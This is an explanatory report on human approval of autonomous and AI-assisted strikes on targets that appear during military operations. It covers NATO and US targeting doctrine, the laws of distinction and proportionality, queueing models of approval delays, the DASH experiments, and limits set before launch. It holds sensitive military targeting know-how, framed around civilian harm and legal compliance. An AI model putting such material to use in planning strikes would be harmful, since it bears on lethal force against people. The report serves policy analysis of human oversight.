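# Human Approval of Autonomous Strikes on Targets That Appear During an Operation

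## Dynamic targeting and the law that applies to it

Targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, choose a weapon and check the result. NATO and the United States divide it into two methods. In deliberate targeting, staff find a target, study it, check it against the law and approve it before the operation begins. Dynamic targeting is a shorter procedure for targets that staff find or choose too late for the deliberate process. Staff usually use it for a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel during the operation, for example, but they use deliberate targeting for a bridge that has been on a planner's list for two years.

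The difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting is whether there is time to schedule the strike in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with stationary targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. American air forces work from an air tasking order, a schedule of missions that normally covers 24 hours. Staff need 72 to 96 hours to produce one, so a headquarters usually has about five orders at different stages: one being flown, one already flown and under assessment, and three in preparation. A truck that analysts locate early enough goes into an order as a deliberate target. A building is a dynamic target if it becomes important after the order has gone out, for example because an enemy commander has just walked into it.

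Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes "on-call" targets, for which planners prepare the strike in full but do not set a time. These strikes are planned through deliberate targeting but usually carried out through dynamic targeting. The doctrine treats self-defence and engagements too immediate for either method separately, so a platoon returning fire uses neither.

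### One planned target

NATO considers an ammunition depot, for example, to be almost always a military target. Before a depot is struck, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, approves broad sets of targets, and the task force commander picks from these when setting objectives. Analysts then locate and identify the depot among everything else in the area. They record its identity, location, function, significance and description in an electronic target folder, which holds intelligence on that target from every available source. NATO keeps the folder afterwards as an operational record.

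Analysts then study what the enemy would lose with the depot and how it would work around the loss. Next, intelligence staff at least one command level above the task force coordinate a check of the folder's accuracy, and can call in specialists who know more. If the folder passes, the depot becomes a candidate for validation. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, which the commander normally chairs, considers whether a strike would serve the campaign, whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when force is allowed) permit it, and whether the sources are credible. The depot may then go on the joint target list, on a restricted list with conditions attached, or on the no-strike list.

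Specialists choose a weapon, fix exact coordinates and estimate the harm to nearby civilians only after a target has been validated. The commander ranks the remaining targets and approves them, and the approved list is a formal order to the air, land and sea commands. NATO requires formal records of the decisions and legal advice, especially for target development and the commander's decision.

The crew's one remaining check before firing is positive identification, which NATO describes as reasonable certainty about both what the object is and where it is. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes this check more narrowly, as deciding whether the object in front of the crew is the target that the board validated. After the strike, staff assess the damage and track civilian casualties.

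Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to argue that targeting is a process and cannot be understood as a single act. By her account, intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of it. In practice the phases overlap and staff return to earlier ones, and the quality of the folder depends on the guidance and intelligence behind it. Still, by the time the crew sees the depot, other people have answered most of the hard questions, with days or months to do so.

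### One unplanned target

Suppose a surveillance drone picks up what looks like a mobile missile launcher on a road where nobody had planned a strike. The Air Force manual, in the edition before its May 2026 revision, sets out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call this sequence the kill chain.

*Find* is the detection itself, which depends on commanders having already told the drone's operators which areas to watch and which kinds of object matter most. In *fix*, staff turn more sensors on the vehicle to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit. They also estimate the availability window, the time between detecting the target and losing the chance to strike it. *Track* means keeping the vehicle in continuous view. If the sensors lose it behind a building, staff may have to fix it again, or find it again. NATO also uses this step to watch how civilians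 move around the target.

Staff in the air operations centre make most of the decisions in the *target* step, which can take the longest. They check the vehicle against the no-strike and restricted lists, review the law and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, choose from the weapons within reach and obtain approval. In the *engage* step, they confirm that the vehicle is hostile and send the order to the crew, who must receive and understand it. The *assess* step is for determining what the strike did and whether another is necessary. NATO adds an "exploit" step before assessment, to take advantage of any opportunity the strike creates.

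Staff may have only minutes to complete all of these steps. They save time by running steps in parallel, and by setting priorities, agreeing on acceptable risk and assigning standby aircraft before a target appears. The sequence can also be shorter if the drone that spots the launcher is armed, because finding and fixing can happen almost together and the strike may go ahead without a long coordination and approval process.

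The Air Force maintains that dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of its steps, not their substance. On paper that is right, since the target step is supposed to cover everything that validation and approval cover for a planned target. But the same Air Force manual warns that compressing the decision raises the risk, and it lists friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and compliance with the law of war among the factors commanders should weigh. The American joint manual of 2018, which Sari quotes, concedes that dynamic targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail". A check that staff perform in four minutes on a partial file is weaker than one they perform over a week on a full file, even though both have the same name.

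It is hard to judge from outside how much weaker, because the detailed American procedures, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), are restricted and public doctrine gives only an outline. The doctrine is also changing. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports, from internal documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The Air Force issued its own revision on 1 May. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), it includes 50 revised definitions and recent changes to dynamic targeting, and adds requirements on reducing and responding to civilian harm.

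### What staff already know when the target appears

Information is already on file for some dynamic targets. Sari, following NATO, distinguishes three cases that differ greatly in how much work remains.

- **Known but not located in time.** The launcher may belong to a battery that analysts have followed for months. Its folder exists and its military function is settled. What is missing is where it is today, and who is standing next to it.
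- **Identified but not selected.** The target may already sit on the joint target list, fully validated, and have ranked too low for that day's order. It needs a weapon, a fresh look at its surroundings and an approval.
- **Wholly unanticipated.** Staff first recognise the target while the operation is under way. There is no folder, and NATO notes that someone must then find the resources to complete its development, validation and ranking.

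Under NATO doctrine, dynamic targeting normally deals with targets that staff already know exist and have partly developed. NATO expects unanticipated targets to be the exception. The number of dynamic strikes is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone knew about the targets beforehand.

The table sets the checks on the depot beside those on a launcher that nobody anticipated.

| Check | Planned depot | Unanticipated launcher |
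|---|---|---|
| Study of the target | Several rounds, recorded in a folder | What sensors can gather while they track it |
| Quality control | Coordinated at least one level above the task force | No separate step in the NATO or Air Force sequence |
| Validation | A board with operations, intelligence and legal staff | Operations-centre staff, within the target step |
| Weapon choice and civilian harm estimate | Specialists, before approval of the list | Same step, with weapons already within reach |
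| Approval | The force commander approves a ranked list | An officer with delegated authority, sometimes by radio to a crew in flight |
| Positive identification | Confirms that this is the depot in the folder | Must also establish what the object is |

Most rows show dynamic targeting compressing a step of the deliberate process. The step closest to being omitted is quality control, which NATO's definition of deliberate targeting requires but neither published dynamic sequence lists. Software may not easily fill that gap. Sari observes that quality control is harder to automate than target discovery because judging whether intelligence is credible usually requires qualitative assessment, although tools can help by corroborating a nomination across several sources.

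Positive identification appears in both columns. For the depot, it means comparing the building with its folder. The launcher can be compared only with a general idea of what launchers look like, so there is no earlier work against which to catch a mistake at this point.

### Why the unplanned share grows

A force that starts a war with a prepared list of targets uses the list up, as happened in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening followed months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning, according to the Department of War. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by his count in the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, and salvos of long-range weapons hit hundreds of preplanned targets.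 A month later the total had passed 11,000, according to Caine in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*.

On 31 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced 200 "dynamic strikes" in a single night and said that aircraft over Iran were increasingly hitting targets on the fly. NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* (2026) explained that the term meant a commander had sent an aircraft already on a mission after an additional target. Two hundred is a large number beside the average of about 370 targets a day (11,000 in 30 days). The figures don't give a reliable percentage, because strikes and targets are different units and one night is not a trend. But they fit the expectation that fixed sites run out first, leaving targets that can move or hide and those the enemy has brought up since the planners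 finished their work.

Armed forces can slow the shift by preparing more targets in advance. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli systems that "bank" targets before a conflict, with AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. With a large bank, some targets that would otherwise have been unexpected already have target folders. Someone must still establish at the time of the strike that the target is there and who is near it.

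### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, uses a similar definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on a definition in international forums. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats this lack of agreement as a critical gap that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed.

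An autonomous weapon is usually understood to "select" a target by matching what it senses to a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signature or a vehicle shape. It attacks an object that matches, but people supply the profile, so the weapon does not decide for itself what kind of thing to attack. An older example is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, which detects, tracks and fires on incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. Sari points out that navies have used such weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and that machine learning is now widening both the range of targets and the settings in which these weapons are used.

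The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If a gunner picks out one tank and launches a missile that guides itself all the way there, the missile is semi-autonomous because the gunner selected the target. How much of the flight the computer controls does not determine the classification.

Decision-support systems detect, rank or recommend targets, and a human must make at least one decision before any force is used. The American Project Maven applies computer vision to video and satellite images to find and classify objects, and RUSI describes the related Maven Smart System as software that hosts, manages and even automates targeting workflows. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data before it suggests a target. Sari acknowledges that some of these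 tools may reduce the operator's decision to confirming what the system recommends. Even then, they differ legally from autonomous weapons, which are subject to the rules on weapons.

Whether a target is planned or unplanned is independent of whether a weapon or an operator selects it. Planners can spend a week preparing a mission in which an autonomous weapon searches a valley for launchers. The mission is otherwise deliberate, but nobody has examined the particular vehicle that the weapon will find. For the purposes of the checks in the table, that vehicle may be as unfamiliar as an unanticipated target. The weapon has far less processing power than a headquarters, and Sari expects that for the foreseeable future such weapons will do only the late parts of target selection, such as matching an object to a profile. If a headquarters doesn't do the earlier parts beforehand, they won't be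 done.

### The legal rules

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it. But many of its rules on attack bind all states as customary law, and Sari considers the duty to verify targets one of them.

**Distinction** (Articles 51 and 52) requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change with the circumstances. A school is a civilian object until soldiers fight from it, and becomes one again when they leave. In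 case of doubt, the law presumes that a place such as a school is civilian. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.

**Proportionality** (Articles 51 and 57) applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker expected at the time of the decision, so the harm that actually results does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

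Under the rule of **precautions** (Article 57), those who plan or decide on an attack must take steps to comply with the other two rules. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the strike would hit something other than a military objective, or would do excessive harm to civilians.

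None of these rules has an exception for targets that appear suddenly. But time pressure affects what counts as "feasible", which NATO interprets as what is practicable in all the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. Bringing in a second drone and waiting for a street to empty may be feasible in an hour but not in three minutes. A short window can therefore reduce how much checking the law requires, but it does not make an unidentified vehicle a military objective.

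Proportionality presupposes a military objective, so operators have to verify that the target is one before they can assess proportionality. Sari concludes that operators who have not fully verified the target when they activate an autonomous weapon cannot complete the proportionality assessment at that point either.

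## How long an approval can take before the target is gone

An approval has to reach the crew or the weapon before the target leaves, so staff have less time for checking when the target will leave soon. They can seldom choose when it leaves, but they have more control over their own delays, which depend on how many people must act, how quickly messages pass between them, and how many other targets are waiting for the same people.

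### Where the minutes go

Detailed public figures are scarce and old. In *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (2005) describe a simulation that their company, SRA International, built for the US Air Force from manuals, site visits and interviews with veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq. Simulated staff took about 8 minutes at best, 20 on average and 29 at worst to process a nominated target, plan and approve the strike, and release the orders. In 1999 General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, had set the goal of striking such targets in "single digit minutes". The simulated average was more than twice that, and it excluded the flight to the target. In *Improving the Kill Chain for Prosecution of Time Sensitive Targets*, Lo and Au compare the 20-minute figure with a 2008 account by Molan in which the process took about an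 hour.

Much of the delay comes from communication. In the operations centre that Lo and Au describe, the first alert goes to a dynamic targeting officer, who asks the intelligence cell to identify the object. The officer must also coordinate the strike with the rest of the campaign, and the centre has liaison officers from the army, navy, marines and special forces. After approval, the targeting officer and a colleague send the pilot a fifteen-line brief, which the pilot must acknowledge. An uncrewed weapon that waits for a person's approval also depends on its radio link. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, lag and unstable signals among the difficulties of using robots in military conditions.

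Staff also need time to understand what they are looking at. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose (2026) that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts used to spend sixteen-hour days watching drone video and had to swivel between eight disconnected screens. Software can probably save the most time at this stage.

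A computer can do some checks on a target almost at once, such as comparing its coordinates with the no-strike list. Other checks have to wait for events, such as a second drone reaching the area. An analyst who cannot tell whether the men around a truck are soldiers may have to wait until they unload it.

Legal advice adds little time if a lawyer sits in the operations centre and has followed the target from the start. It adds more if staff have to explain the whole case to the lawyer by telephone. Briefing the target engagement authority, the person who may approve the strike, can cause a similar delay. Lo and Au place that authority with the chief of combat operations or a higher commander, and staff usually have to find and brief a higher commander first.

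Officials do not always distinguish these parts in their claims about AI. Stanley told the House subcommittee in May 2026 that software had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" during the war with Iran. He also said it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region from weeks to hours. The two figures must describe different processes, and he did not specify the steps in either. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, was clearer in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!. He said AI tools help staff sift data in seconds, while people still decide what to shoot and when. By his account, the time an officer takes to decide is additional to those seconds.

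An autonomous weapon avoids nearly all of this delay because nobody has to approve the individual target. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a false identification by the weapon can therefore kill someone immediately. Per-target approval, which requires a person to approve each target before it is struck, brings back at least some of the delay.

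### How long the target stays

The availability window depends mostly on what the enemy does, so staff can only estimate it. The table uses illustrative speeds and distances to compare four kinds of target with the simulated 20-minute average.

| Target | What closes the window | Likely length | Effect of a 20-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | The enemy empties it or stops using it | Days or longer | Little; the site can usually go into a planned order |
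| Parked launcher | The crew drives away | Minutes to hours, unknown to the attacker | May come too late |
| Moving vehicle | Sensors lose it, or it enters a crowded area | As long as the track holds | At 60 km/h, the vehicle has gone 20 km |
| Incoming missile | Impact | 50 seconds, at 300 metres a second from 15 km away | Far too late |

No headquarters can approve each missile interception. A commander has to decide beforehand when the defensive system may fire, and an operator can at most stop it.

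The time available to strike a moving vehicle depends on the attacker's sensors as well as on the driver. Suppose a drone loses sight of a truck that can travel at 60 km/h in any direction. After 8 minutes the truck may be anywhere in a circle of about 200 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the circle covers more than 1,250. If the drone keeps the truck in view, the same 20-minute delay matters much less. *Dynamic tactical targeting* (Hanselman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2004) describes a programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, to coordinate sensors so that they kept track of a mobile target throughout the targeting cycle, which saves the time needed to find it again before the strike.

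### Why a busy approval cell falls behind

The times given so far are for a single target. If several targets need approval at once, some have to wait, and the wait can be longer than the review itself. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any real headquarters.

One approval cell takes 6 minutes per target on average, so it can handle 10 an hour. Targets arrive at random. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. Queueing theory then gives the chance that a decision takes longer than *t* hours, counting both the wait and the handling:

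exp(−(10 − arrivals per hour) × *t*)

For an availability window of 15 minutes, *t* is 0.25 hours. With 4 arrivals an hour, the exponent is −1.5, and 22 percent of decisions come too late. The table shows this result and some busier cases.

| Arrangement | Targets per hour | Average time to a decision | Decisions later than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell, 6 minutes per target | 4 | 10 minutes | 22% |
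| One cell, 6 minutes per target | 8 | 30 minutes | 61% |
| One cell, 6 minutes per target | 9 | 60 minutes | 78% |
| One cell, 3 minutes per target | 8 | 5 minutes | 5% |
| Two cells sharing a queue, 6 minutes per target | 8 | 7 minutes | 12% |

The average delay triples when arrivals rise from 4 targets an hour to 8, even though the cell is still idle a fifth of the time. The delay depends on spare capacity, which falls from 6 targets an hour to 2. Random arrivals come in bunches, and the cell needs spare capacity to recover from them. If four targets arrive together, the cell takes about 24 minutes to work through them. About three more arrive in that time at 8 an hour, compared with fewer than two at 4 an hour. The cell cannot use its earlier idle minutes to catch up, because it had nothing to work on then.

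Halving the handling time helps more than adding a second cell. With two cells, a target seldom waits long before somebody starts on it, but handling it still takes 6 minutes on average. Even with no queue, 8 percent of decisions would take more than 15 minutes, so a second cell can bring the share fairly close to 8 percent but not below it.

Doubling nominations from 4 to 8 targets an hour also adds almost no timely approvals. The cell still makes only about 3.1 decisions an hour within the window, because it spends so much of its time on targets that have already gone. Software that finds targets faster can therefore put heavy pressure on the people who approve them without producing many more useful strikes. Newman and colleagues use the phrase "moving the bottleneck" for the general problem of a new system speeding up one part of a process while the delay reappears in another. In their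 simulation, a task at one desk took up to about 14 minutes, although the work itself never took more than about 7.

The example omits several features of real operations. Targets in a battle may arrive in larger bunches than chance would produce, for instance when an enemy battery opens fire, which makes delays worse. Staff can ease delays by dropping targets that have disappeared and taking urgent ones first. Real checks take some minimum time, but the exponential distribution allows a decision in a few seconds. Most importantly, the formula measures only whether a decision is quick, not whether it is right. Halving the handling time therefore improves the result equally whether staff save the time by using a better map display or by not looking for the second entrance to a building.

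### One operator and several drones

The same arithmetic applies to an operator supervising several drones. If each drone sends two requests an hour and each decision takes 6 minutes, two drones produce the 22 percent case and four produce the 61 percent case. With five, requests arrive as fast as the operator can answer them, and the queue grows without limit. The operator can supervise more drones if each sends fewer requests, but the drones then make more decisions without human approval.

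Hepworth and colleagues list a high ratio of robots to people among the strains on operators, along with injury, fatigue and the loss of a team leader. They make a conceptual argument for preferring "command" to "control", meaning that the person states the intent and the limits, and the machines work within them. This would reduce the number of approval requests, but the operator would also look at fewer individual targets.

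Lo and Au studied workload in the operations centre. They could not experiment on the targeting process during live exercises, so they built a simulation from manuals, interviews, computer logs and more than 50 hours of observation. Their software breaks each task into seeing, hearing, thinking and physical action, and scores the load of each from 0 to 7. It can identify moments when one officer has to listen to a radio call, read a chat message and judge a proposed strike at the same time. The changes they proposed to working arrangements had good results in a later exercise. They also report that Kilduff and colleagues used the same software to study an infantry company, and found that its soldiers were overloaded and occasionally made decisions based on poor information. An overloaded person may therefore make a bad decision on time, and measuring only delay would not reveal it.

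### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force tested AI help with such decisions in 2025, in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first experiment, the Air Force concluded that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve air battle managers' decisions (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, 2025). The second and third experiments produced more specific results.

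DASH 2, held in July, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six industry teams and one military team watched crews do this by hand and then had two weeks to develop software for it. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the unaided crews, with similar accuracy. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. A commander may not want 300 options for one problem, and if only 70 percent were valid,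 someone would have to reject about 90 of them.

DASH 3, in September, moved on to whole plans. American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools from six companies worked on problems ranging from an airstrike to the protection of a drifting Navy ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent for the best tool. The AI tools were up to 90 percent faster, which would mean about two minutes.

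Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the comparison needs caveats. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the best tools retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent score had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The 97 percent is the best tool's score, whereas the 48 percent covers all the human plans together. Ohlund considered none of the six tools ready for operational use.

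These are still large differences, and some would probably remain in a fairer test. But they concern choosing weapons and drafting plans, and drafting is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff develop an executable plan. Neither experiment measured whether an officer could tell that the object on the screen was the wrong target. If planning takes two minutes instead of 19, plans reach the approving officer sooner and that officer's queue gets longer.

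Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly criticises current evaluations of military AI for revealing little about how people use the systems under time pressure and within a hierarchy, where over-reliance is a known risk. DASH 3 included time pressure, but its published scores compare human plans with machine plans. A better test of approval would plant some wrong targets among the recommendations and count how many an officer catches before the deadline.

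### Who sets the tempo

The military case for speed is that the side that decides faster gains an advantage. Officers often describe this using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the cycle that each side repeats in a fight. ABC17 News quotes Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, as saying that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must complete this loop. The argument for speed is plainly right for an incoming missile and nearly as clear for a launcher about to fire, since waiting may lead to deaths on the attacker's own side.

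The time limit is much less clear for the rest of the target list. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* states that the air tasking cycle is flexible enough for staff to plan and attack most *mobile* targets deliberately. According to Air Force figures that Newman and colleagues cite, American forces flew 156 missions against "time-sensitive" targets and 686 against other dynamic targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while staff nominated some 30,000 targets. Missions and nominations are not directly comparable, but urgent strikes were evidently a small part of that campaign. The 200 dynamic strikes that the Pentagon announced for one night over Iran in 2026 suggest a different pattern, but they do not show how many of those targets would have escaped by morning.

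Commanders also decide which targets count as urgent. Under American doctrine at the time of the Iraq war, a target was time-sensitive if the joint force commander designated it as needing an immediate response, either because it threatened friendly forces or because it was a valuable and fleeting opportunity. Although threats come from the enemy, the commander chooses how valuable an opportunity must be to justify a shortened check, and how many drones and analysts look for new targets.

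The queueing example shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose half of the 8 targets an hour are buildings that will still be there tomorrow. If the cell puts them aside whenever a fleeting target comes in, the fleeting targets wait only as long as they would if 4 targets arrived an hour, and the share of late decisions on them falls from 61 percent to 22 percent. Like putting the buildings aside, better tracking reduces late decisions without cutting the time spent checking each target. If continuous surveillance extends the window from 15 minutes to an hour, the share of late decisions at 8 targets an hour falls to 14 percent.

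A drone that follows one truck for an hour while awaiting approval cannot search for others, and the truck may drive into a town where a strike would endanger many more people. Ground troops under fire may not be able to wait that long. So a commander cannot postpone every strike on a target that is not a missile. But anyone who claims that approval is too slow should identify the target that would escape and explain why nobody could keep watching it.

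Speed was also the subject of a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose notice lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, similarly worries that as targeting cycles get shorter, human judgment may become a procedure that officers complete without reflection.

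Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes a ban on autonomy, proposes a minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. It argues that human judgment exercised in less time should be presumed unreliable in many settings. Five seconds would rule out approval by reflex and may be enough to read a short recommendation, but it is not long enough to bring in a second sensor or consult a lawyer. Against the missile in the table, which covers 1.5 km in five seconds, even this delay uses up a tenth of the window.

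## Setting the limits before launch

A commander who cannot approve each target in time can instead approve a class of targets before launch, within set limits of place, time and number. Under this pre-authorisation, an autonomous weapon attacks any targets it finds that match the class and fall within those limits. This avoids waiting for approval of each target, but staff have to decide without knowing which vehicle the weapon will find or who will be near it.

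The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that commanders must ensure that every strike an autonomous weapon could carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any moment while the weapon is active. They must also allow for relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of possible outcomes small. A limit is therefore useful to the extent that it rules out unlawful strikes.

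### What each limit does and costs

| Limit | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | Attacking civilian objects that resemble a target | The enemy can use types that are not on the list |
| Search area | Meeting more look-alikes, in places staff know less well | Targets escape by driving out |
| Duration | Acting on information that has gone out of date | Less time to find a hidden target |
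| Number of strikes | Repeating the same mistake | Real targets survive once the weapons reach the cap |
| Required certainty | Attacking on a weak match | The weapon passes over real targets that are partly hidden |
| Excluded places | Hitting villages, hospitals or friendly troops | The enemy can shelter there |
| Conditions for stopping | Continuing after the reason for the attack has gone | Someone must keep watch and be able to reach the weapon |
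| Action when communications fail | Attacking when nobody can call the weapon back | The enemy may be able to end the search by jamming |

The choice of target class matters most where civilians own similar objects. Two Dutch advisory bodies warned in AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) that a weapon which recognises vehicles by heat and shape might attack a school bus. In a working paper for treaty talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) recommends allowing autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships, which are military however they are used. A pickup truck full of soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and a sensor may not be able to tell it from a farmer's. The ICRC's rule would therefore make autonomous weapons much less useful against a force that travels in pickups.

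Searching a larger area or for longer raises the chance that a weapon will mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon searches 160 square kilometres with two civilian trucks in each, and mistakes one truck in a thousand for a missile launcher. It examines about 320 trucks, so the chance of at least one false match is 27 percent. In an area a tenth of that size, the chance is 3 percent. If another 100 trucks drive into the larger area every hour, a four-hour search raises the chance to 51 percent. These figures hold if the weapon examines each truck once and its errors are independent. The share of strikes that go wrong also depends on how many real launchers are left to find.

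A cap on strikes helps when mistakes have a common cause, though it does not make the first mistake less likely. If one weapon mistakes a certain model of tractor for a launcher, others with the same software probably will too, and a pause after the first strike gives staff a chance to discover the error before it is repeated. Requiring a closer match reduces the chance of a first mistake, but the score measures only how closely an object resembles the target profile, so a burnt-out launcher may still score well.

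Sometimes the area itself is a military objective. In a 2018 working paper quoted in *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), the US delegation in Geneva gave the example of an enemy headquarters complex. The delegation argued that using a weapon that can operate only inside the complex is much like firing artillery at the complex. The comparison does not extend to a valley with a few launchers in it. The AIV report points out that the law forbids treating an area as a single target if it contains only scattered military targets among a concentration of civilians.

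SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written with the ICRC, finds that a longer gap in time or space between activation and strike generally makes the consequences less predictable, but that this depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979, for example, sat on the deep ocean floor, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo at any hostile submarine it detected. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, rated the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and allied submarine crews knew where the minefields were. A long wait does little harm where nothing civilian can arrive, but even an hour may be too long on a road, where civilians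 can appear at any time.

### Why the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small jet-powered munition that the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that fired and then hid. By Work's account, it could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It could search a larger area if the targets were closer, because it had more fuel left. The Federation of American Scientists' technical description gives a smaller search area of 33 square nautical miles and a powered flight of up to 30 minutes.

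The early tests went well. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that an unpowered version of LOCAAS, released 1.8 km away, picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tanks. This was a fair test of whether the seeker could tell two military vehicles apart. Searching 160 square kilometres is harder because the munition encounters many more objects, including civilian ones. A programme slide, FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, listed advanced recognition algorithms as necessary to limit false alarms during wide-area search.

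Work explains in the CNAS paper that the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. The link was feasible. According to Aerospace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005), the manufacturer reported an October 2005 flight with data links and an operator in which the weapon was successfully redirected.

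Deveraux thinks cost also held back the searching weapons of that period, since commanders hesitate to use an expensive munition without a known target. He expects AI and mass-produced drones to make them more willing. Cheap drones do solve the cost problem, but they may bring back the one that worried the Pentagon. If recognition becomes ten times more reliable and commanders send weapons to examine ten times as many vehicles, the expected number of mistakes stays the same.

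### Deveraux's four pillars

Brennan Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, argues that American policy covers the development of autonomous weapons in detail but gives commanders little guidance on using them. The Pentagon's directive contains the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. Deveraux proposes basing such guidance on four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

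Certification means that people who plan for or launch these weapons should hold a formal qualification. One organisation would be responsible for doctrine and training, and candidates would study in a classroom before going through simulated missions. Accountability means that a commander answers for unintended attacks, with set procedures for reporting and investigating them.

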